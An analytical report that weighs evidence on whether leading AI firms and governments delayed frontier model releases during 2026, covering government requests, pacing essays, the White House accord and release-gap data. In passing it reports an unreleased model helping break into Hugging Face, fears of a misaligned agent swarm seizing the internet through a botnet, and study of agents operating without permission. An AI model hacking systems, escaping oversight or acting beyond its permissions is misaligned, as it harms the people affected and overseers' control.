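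VandeHei's broader and more important claim was that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If that is accurate, the government was responsible for some delays that firms have presented as their own decisions or never mentioned. He named no models, dates or sources. The models could include Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, which the public already knew about, or they could be systems the public has never heard of. VandeHei is a well-connected journalist who approved of the arrangement, so he had no obvious reason to invent the claim, but it still needs a second source. Even if true, it would not show that the firms had made any agreement with each other.

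### Chinese chatbots during the 2025 university entrance exam

In China, several competing firms switched off the same ability on the same days. More than 13 million students had registered for the June 2025 gaokao, the national university entrance exam. A student who photographed a question and sent it to a chatbot might get the answer within seconds.

Bloomberg reported on 9 June that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi had suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Both companies told users that this was to keep the exam fair. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but refused to answer questions about exam papers. Alibaba told Qwen users that the service was frozen during exam hours from 7 to 10 June. The companies announced little or nothing publicly, and the news spread largely through students who complained on the social network Weibo.

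No Chinese authority published an order to the AI firms, and no such order has leaked. The firms may have received a private instruction or an informal request, or they may have made the same choice independently. The available evidence does not settle which. They had enough reasons to act without being told, and the exam dates are public, so they could have timed it themselves. Since 2015, China's criminal law has punished people who organise cheating in national exams or supply the answers. No company would want its chatbot involved in a scandal like the one in 2021, when a candidate in Wuhan uploaded pictures of the maths paper to a homework app during the exam.

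Two firms blocked all photographs and two blocked only exam questions. This is weak evidence against a detailed government order, which would probably have produced the same restriction everywhere. However, a vague instruction to prevent cheating would explain the differences just as well as independent decisions would, and Chinese regulators often guide companies in private. Each firm perhaps chose to act because it expected officials to disapprove otherwise, but this is a guess.

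The firms' purpose is much clearer than what prompted them to act. They disabled a feature for a few hours a day to prevent a specific kind of cheating, and restored it when the exams ended. Users noticed almost immediately because they already relied on the feature.

### Marc Andreessen's account of a government plan

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funds AI start-ups, has described a government plan more ambitious than any of these delays. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast *Honestly* that he had attended "absolutely horrifying" meetings with Biden administration officials in Washington that May. He said they told him not to fund AI start-ups because the government would not allow them to exist. Under the plan, he said, AI would belong to two or three large companies that worked closely with the government, which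 would protect them from competition and control what they did.

Andreessen said he asked officials how they could lock down AI when its mathematics was taught everywhere. He said they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He noted that he was paraphrasing part of the conversation.

In March 2025, Ezra Klein of the New York Times read a version of the story to Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once. He disputed the story's picture of the administration's aims but did not give his own account of what each person had said. He pointed to its record on competition, including a section of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and instructions for agencies to buy AI from a range of suppliers.

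Nobody has published a recording, minutes or an official's notes of the meetings. The best support for Andreessen's account is that he and his partner Ben Horowitz, who was also there, described the part about classifying mathematics on their podcast in July 2024, two months after the meetings and before the election. That makes it unlikely that they invented the whole exchange later. By that July, however, both had decided to support Trump, and their firm had invested heavily in the start-ups that such a plan would have harmed.

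The Biden administration's public record is mostly evidence against a plan to confine AI to three companies. Its 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but did not limit how many firms could build them. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended against restricting AI models whose weights anyone can download. A government would have to suppress such models to carry out such a plan. Officials may have told Andreessen that frontier AI would probably end up with a few firms because it cost so much, and that the state could classify dangerous research if it had to. If he disliked both ideas, he could easily have understood them as one plan.

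Even if Andreessen's account is accurate, it concerns who may build AI. He did not say that officials wanted to keep finished models from the public. Trump, whom Andreessen had endorsed, revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2026, the Trump administration did choose which customers could use a new model.

### How soon the public found out

| Case | Basis | How it became public | How soon |
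|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control order | Anthropic announced it | Same day |
| GPT-5.6 | Request | Leak from a staff meeting, then OpenAI's own post | Leak one day after the meeting, post two days after |
| Chinese exam restrictions | Unknown | Users noticed, then the press reported it | About two days |
| Pause in cryptography research | Request | Leak to a newspaper | Weeks after the request, months after talks began |
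| Models reportedly rejected or pulled back | Unknown | One journalist's report | Unknown |

Delays stayed secret longest when no customers were waiting. Anthropic could not have hidden the loss of access to two models that people were paying for, and OpenAI could not easily have launched GPT-5.6 to 20 organisations without explaining why everyone else had to wait. A pause in laboratory research inconveniences only the researchers, and officials can likewise stop an unannounced model without customers noticing. VandeHei's claim about unnamed models is therefore harder to dismiss than a rumour about a product already on sale.

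Firms were also quicker to disclose an order they opposed than a request they had accepted. Anthropic published its objection to the export controls within hours. OpenAI had discussed GPT-5.6 with officials for a month before the leak, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet acknowledged that the NSA asked them to pause anything. The table includes only cases that became public, so it cannot show how many requests remain secret.

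## Public calls by rival firms to slow down together

While officials dealt with AI firms in private, the firms' leaders argued in public that they should all slow down together. Rivals that already had a secret pact would have little need to ask governments to help them reach one. But a public campaign also gives rivals a respectable reason to talk to each other, so the exact promises each of them made matter.

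### The June posts and the July statement

In early June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm, called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or temporarily pause frontier development together, Quartz reported. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors and may eventually do so without people. Clark had said in a London lecture in May that this could happen within two years, according to To Vima.

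Anthropic did not offer to pause alone, arguing that a pause by one company would be easier to carry out but would mainly change who was in the lead, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). It planned to study the systems that a slowdown would need and to hold talks with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI firms. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* supported the warning but argued that Anthropic had understated how hard the technology would be to control. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made their similar call for an international organisation the same month. Neither firm proposed to start slowing down, though both wanted the option to do so later.

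On 28 July employees of rival firms published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller developers such as Thinking Machines. A copy of the list saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that senior executives signed too. They included Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

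TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces much of the letter. The signatories wrote that society might need to "buy time" to deal with new risks. But they said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet had the technical or governance tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

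Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, Axios reported. OpenAI had therefore worked on a text that a rival's chief executive and many of its employees then signed. This was a form of coordination, but it produced only a published request to a government.

### Amodei's September essay

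By September the firms were under heavy political pressure. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". Nine days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally badly aligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

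In 2023 Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believed that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He added that the public would have more time to deliberate about how to use AI. This is the closest the essay comes to the popular belief, but Amodei mentioned it as an extra benefit, and he wanted the public to take part in decisions, which is different from getting people used to a product.

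His plan has three steps, which firms and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier firm admits embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the firm with access close to an employee's.
2. Frontier firms in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

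Anthropic committed only to hosting the evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. They would examine training as well as finished models, check that the firm kept its promises, and report incidents. Amodei compared them with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A joint slowdown would depend on such evaluators, because a firm has no other convincing way to show its rivals that it has slowed down.

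An agreement between rival firms to limit progress might need an antitrust exemption. Amodei described four levels of a possible deal with China, from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a general slowdown or pause.

### What his rivals endorsed

Three rivals replied within nine hours. The table is based on Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), except for Altman's promise about evaluators, which comes from the Los Angeles Times.

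| Who replied | What he endorsed | What he promised for his firm |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI | The essay in general: "Dario is right" | Nothing reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need "to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay, with details that "need working through" | Nothing reported |

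Berkowitz wrote that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace of development. That describes Altman's reply fairly but overstates the support in the other two. Nobody named a date, a model or an amount by which his firm would slow down.

Altman then explained that pacing did not mean stopping. Progress would remain rapid, but it "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, require significant resources. By this definition, a firm is pacing whenever it slows down to put more resources into safety, which it can do without a rival's agreement. Altman also said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety.

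Musk made the remark that comes closest to the popular belief. He said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The article paraphrases him, so his exact words may have been narrower, and it does not report him saying that any firm was doing this. Amodei's essay, which Musk had just praised, called for firms to slow the improvement of their models. Under Musk's version, models would improve as fast as before, but the public would fall further behind.

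Backlash may well have influenced the timing. Berkowitz noted that members of Congress were begging for time to act on AI before the midterm elections, and suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the firms were trying to limit backlash by publicly promising restraint, rather than quietly practising it as many people believe.

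### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Amodei and Musk. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

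1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and auditors.

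These commitments do not limit the speed of development or release. They include no cap on capability, no waiting period, and no test result that would stop a training run or a launch. A company could satisfy all four layers and release models faster than before. Repairs may take time, but each company decides how much. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, so two firms could both pass after quite different tests.

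The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This lets rivals talk regularly with the government's approval. The clause covers safety standards and does not mention release dates, though anyone who suspects hidden coordination can reasonably ask what else the companies discuss at these meetings.

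Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that laws might follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* called the safeguards sensible but predicted that the pledge "won't slow anyone down". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step but said it left other questions unanswered.

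The White House added deadlines on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are for setting up oversight and do not delay the release of any model.

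### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from voluntary steps to legislation. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives a full summary of his five principles, which would apply to firms at or near the frontier:

1. Firms must assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as at general release. They must also publish serious incidents.
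2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, must test models and audit firms. Officials could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
3. Firms must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Firms must wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could extend the wait.
5. Officials could block the training or deployment of models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

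Such a law would make it much harder to stockpile finished models in secret, because officials and evaluators would learn of a model when training began.

The waiting period would slow development without directly delaying release. Suppose a firm needs four months to build each model and cannot start until the previous one is available to help. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to seven months and cut the firm's output from three models a year to about 1.7. This is an upper bound, because researchers would keep working with older models during the wait. The firm could sell the new model to the public throughout. Customers might therefore use it before the firm's researchers could use it to build a successor, which is the reverse of the popular belief.

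OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later, written by Altman and Brockman. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wanted industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and they wanted developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

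OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance on average (strictly, the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki had put forward the idea on 22 November. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

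Diario TI also cites criticism that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that firms respected it, or what would happen to a firm that broke it. Without those details, the limit is far from an agreement that rivals could keep. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick. OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly over who should decide, since OpenAI would rely on standards agreed between developers and Anthropic on the law.

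### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done alone

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining and its 14-day wait came with the November essay. The wait is a trial, much shorter than the one Amodei wants Congress to require, and it exempts safety and security research. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires staff to use tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses.

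Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) states that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If accurate, this would matter more for the popular belief than anything above, because it would be a delay in release and not only in development. But Freedom Bunker is a weak source, and ABC News covered the same essay at length without mentioning a pause in releases. The reason given is also misuse, not public feeling.

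OpenAI has disclosed less about its own measures. It has promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. It described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In the same essay, it complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. The complaint fits OpenAI's request for common standards, and a secret pact would be of little use if its members did not know what the others were doing, although a firm in such a pact might make the same complaint to mislead people.

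Both firms have given embedded evaluators access, but less than they promised. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. TheZvi praised both companies for the commitment but wrote that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He concluded that they had withheld full employee access to protect trade secrets. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution had warned in September that companies would keep control of this kind of auditing until they made their commitments firm and public.

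METR, an outside organization, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. The estimate, published weeks before the November essay, covers a longer period than the campaign, so it cannot show that the September promises had no effect, but Anthropic was certainly not progressing slowly when it called for a slowdown.

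### Objections to the campaign

Some critics think the firms propose far too little. TheZvi doubted that Anthropic's best safety practices were anywhere near adequate, and asked how a law would stop a firm from gaming its own risk reports. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined. Amodei says he opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes firms can build it safely. Only the first reason disappears if every country pauses, but TheZvi found no explanation of why Amodei believes firms can build AI safely.

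Others object to the people making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told his followers that a small group of "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly independent of firms and governments decide how fast AI development goes.

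David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that the campaign was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's later postponement partly answers him, as do two positions Amodei took in November. He opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect firms from lawsuits. A company that wanted only comfortable rules would probably have asked for both the federal law and the protection. Still, the postponement did not visibly hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though the essay also contained commercial news about how Claude had sped up the company's own software work.

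Trump objected on grounds of national power. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that within three days of the September essay he had called fear of AI a "hoax", asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and declared that "Whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Altman replied indirectly, saying Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Amodei accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, but argued that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little of that lead. He puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese developers kept their pace, delaying the leading model by six weeks would use up roughly 12% to 23% of it.

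Chinese state media saw the same essay as an attack on China. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, which called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. The charge has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while asking China to cooperate. But the slowdown would burden American firms first. Amodei also welcomed a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

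The New Indian Express argued that a speed limit on AI self-improvement would be harder to verify than the Cold War missile caps to which Amodei compared it. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could solve this problem inside American companies, but nobody has proposed a realistic way to place them in Chinese ones.

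### Whether a rival's promise has delayed anything

No firm is known to have delayed a named capability because its rivals promised to do the same. OpenAI said that when it paused in September, it did not know what standards its rivals followed. Anthropic presented its postponement as its own decision, which it hoped others would find useful, and did not make it conditional on what other firms did. Both firms slowed down alone for a limited time, after arguing that no company could risk doing so.

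Google had made no comparable announcement by the end of November. Freedom Bunker reported that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay. If the leading firms had secretly agreed in September to hold back new models, Google broke the agreement within weeks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ended its own delay in response.

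## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

If the leading firms were jointly holding back finished models, the gap between finishing a model and releasing it should be long at each firm, and the gaps should have grown at about the same time. This is hard to check because firms announce the day a model goes on sale but seldom say when training ended or when staff began using it. Mythos Preview, which staff began using on 24 February 2026, is a rare exception.

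### Release gaps from GPT-4 to Astra

When the start date is missing, the date of the first known outside test can be used instead, because the model must have existed by then. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected such dates from system cards and testers' reports, with help from an AI model. The table combines them with dates from developers and Epoch AI. "At least" marks a gap counted from outside access or another sign that the model already existed.

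| Model | End of training or first internal use | First known outside access | General release | Known gap | Reason given for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | August 2022 or later | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | To be confident that release was safe |
| GPT-5 | Unpublished | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days | Unfinished work, computing capacity |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unpublished | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days | No delay announced |
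| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unpublished | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days | No delay announced |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unpublished | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | No delay announced |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | By 30 March 2026 | None, but the similar Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 | 105 days to Fable 5 | Hacking ability |
| GPT-5.5 | Unpublished | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 21 days | No delay announced |
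| GPT-5.6 | Unpublished | About late May 2026 | 9 July 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Government request |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 or later | Unpublished | 1 September 2026 | At most 3 months | No delay announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | Unpublished | 3 September 2026, selected organisations first | At least 33 days | Hacking ability, security of training |

Fable 5.1 is the only model with an upper limit on the time between the end of training and release. Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, so training cannot have ended before then.

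The five models in the table that came out between August 2025 and April 2026 have known gaps of 7 to 28 days, with a median of 12. These figures are certainly too low, and Mythos Preview gives some idea of by how much. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reported from leaked documents that early-access customers were using the model by 30 March 2026. Anthropic's staff had already had it for 34 days. Someone who knew only about the customers would have counted 71 days to the release of Fable 5 instead of 105, missing a third of the gap. For an ordinary model with a gap of a few weeks, the missing part could easily be larger than the part outsiders can see.

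Other omissions make the typical gap look too long. Anthropic published the start date for Mythos Preview because the model was unusual, and it held a special review before staff could use it. Routine models get no such announcement. Some of the time in the table was also spent finishing the product. The versions that outside testers receive can differ meaningfully from the ones on sale, as miclchen warns, so a firm that gave testers a model on 10 July may not have had a version it could sell that day.

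A model's release date can depend on where the customer lives. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that the firms had sometimes released models in Europe late or not at all. The table uses the earliest release dates.

The longest gap, GPT-4's, ended more than three years before the 2026 campaign for a joint slowdown. Gaps lengthened from about April 2026, as would be expected from a joint slowdown, but the three long gaps that year had separate causes: Anthropic's own decision, a request from the White House, and OpenAI's safety framework.

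### From days to capability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a rough way to convert a gap in days into a difference in capability. According to Epoch AI, the best released models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 12 days corresponds to about half a point and a gap of 105 days to about four points. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart, differ by eight points.

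This conversion assumes steady progress, but Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases. Opus 4.6, then the best Claude model on sale, had been out for only 19 days when staff began using the much stronger Mythos Preview. For most of that spring, the public was probably further behind Anthropic's staff than the average rate of progress implies.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that was stronger than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 seems to fit the idea of a hidden reserve, but TheZvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the index, or about a month of progress.

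Model 2 did better on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, scoring 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. TheZvi guessed that the index understated the model's abilities because Anthropic had not given it general skills that its internal work didn't need. If so, the size of the lead depends on the task, and it was largest in AI research, where a firm gains most from keeping a model to itself.

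The lead may not have lasted long. The risk report covered events up to mid-July, and on 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, describing the underlying model as its "latest and most capable". If that description took internal models into account, the public had access to a model at least as capable as Model 2 within about seven weeks of the report's cutoff, except for the abilities that safeguards block.

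### Unreleased models that the firms advertise

OpenAI and Anthropic were both using unreleased models in late 2026, and the public knows this because the firms publicized the models' mathematical results. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

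Outsiders can't calculate a release gap from either announcement without knowing when each model finished training and which later product, if any, the firm built from it. The results show that the models are exceptionally good at mathematics, but not how good they are at anything else.

AI firms have routinely announced results from unreleased models for more than a year. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal (The Decoder, *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). In February 2026 it published an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in a research-level challenge (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions results from an unreleased research version of Claude. Epoch AI's list of models includes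 a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, dated 8 May 2026 and marked "unreleased".

OpenAI advertised Astra in the same way. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, 33 days before Astra's release, credits an internal version of "Astra, our next major model". OpenAI released an earlier model, o3, on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it on 20 December 2024.

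A firm that wanted the public to underestimate AI would not run these advertisements, so they contradict the version of the popular belief in which firms hide how capable their models have become. They also make it harder for rivals to mislead one another, as the companies in razodactyl's thought experiment did, because each can read what the others' unreleased models have proved.

A believer in deliberate slowing could answer that firms advertise selectively. A proof about infinite-dimensional spaces impresses investors and recruits, and it puts very few people out of work. A firm worried about backlash might publicise its model's mathematics and keep quiet about the model's ability to run an accounts department. Model 2 is some evidence against this, because Anthropic disclosed that staff relied on it for coding and agentic work, which are commercially threatening skills. But Anthropic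 disclosed this in a long risk report, partly because its own policy requires such reports, so it was hardly an advertisement.

The public has also learned about unreleased models by accident. Mythos Preview became known through a leak. OpenAI acknowledged an unnamed model, since deactivated, because it had helped break into Hugging Face. There are probably other unreleased models that the public doesn't know about, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

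For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an outside group, access to their most capable internal models and private information about trends in progress. METR was studying whether AI agents could start operating without permission, not whether firms were withholding products, and it published no ranking of the four. It also relied on each firm to say which model was its best, and any firm could have withdrawn quietly. Still, if the four firms had been hiding more capable models together, they would have taken a considerable risk by letting the same assessor into all of them.

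### Launch dates as a test of competition

If firms were jointly slowing releases, the gap between unreleased and released models should lengthen at every participating firm, those firms should stop trying to launch ahead of one another, and firms outside the agreement should catch up with what the participants sell. Independent competition should instead produce short, uneven gaps and clusters of launches as firms respond to each other.

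Launches do cluster. Epoch AI's dates show that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, with GPT-5 following two days later. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out between 13 and 24 November. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Google followed with Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later.

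Chance could explain some of the shared launch dates, because the firms launch so often. Between January 2025 and April 2026, a period with about 346 weekdays, Anthropic had nine major launch dates and OpenAI had 12. If each firm had picked weekdays at random, they would have shared 0.3 dates on average, with about a 4% chance of sharing two or more. The true chance is somewhat higher because both firms favour the middle of the week. The shared dates therefore suggest, but do not prove, that the firms watch each other.

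Shared dates alone don't rule out a pact either, since rivals who had agreed to wait might also agree to launch together so that nobody gained an advantage. It is more revealing that OpenAI and Anthropic each put a new top model on sale during the other's most publicised delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced that it would not sell Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, when OpenAI was still holding Astra. For a pact to fit these releases, both firms must have been holding back something even better, and for April and September there is no evidence of that beyond what the firms have disclosed.

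Other details point to haste. Anthropic wrote that it had made Fable 5's safeguards broad and less precise "in order to launch Fable more quickly". These safeguards caused the excessive refusals that customers complained about. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) shows that the company had been promising such a release since 28 May. If Anthropic had wanted a pretext for waiting, it could have kept refining the safeguards.

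Outside testers have had very little time to evaluate models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. Firms wanting to slow their releases could have given testers those weeks and been praised for it.

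Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) presented even the cautious launch of Astra as an attempt to regain the initiative, and reported OpenAI's claim that the model surpassed Anthropic's best. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), said one reason for such rivalry is that firms recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it.

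### The distance to open-weight and Chinese models

Developers outside an alleged pact have no reason to wait for its members. If the leading American firms began to hold back models, the ones they sell should lose ground to Chinese models and to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

By the spring of 2026, the lead of closed models over open-weight ones had grown slightly, whereas a slowdown in closed releases would be expected to narrow it. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three in Epoch AI's previous analysis, from October 2025. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months,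 with a range of four to 14.

These estimates are less exact than they look. Edwards and Emberson put open models four months behind, but also eight index points behind, which would take nearly seven months to close at 14 points a year. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese models only 2.7% behind the best American ones. A small difference in score can still take months to close, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimates in months.

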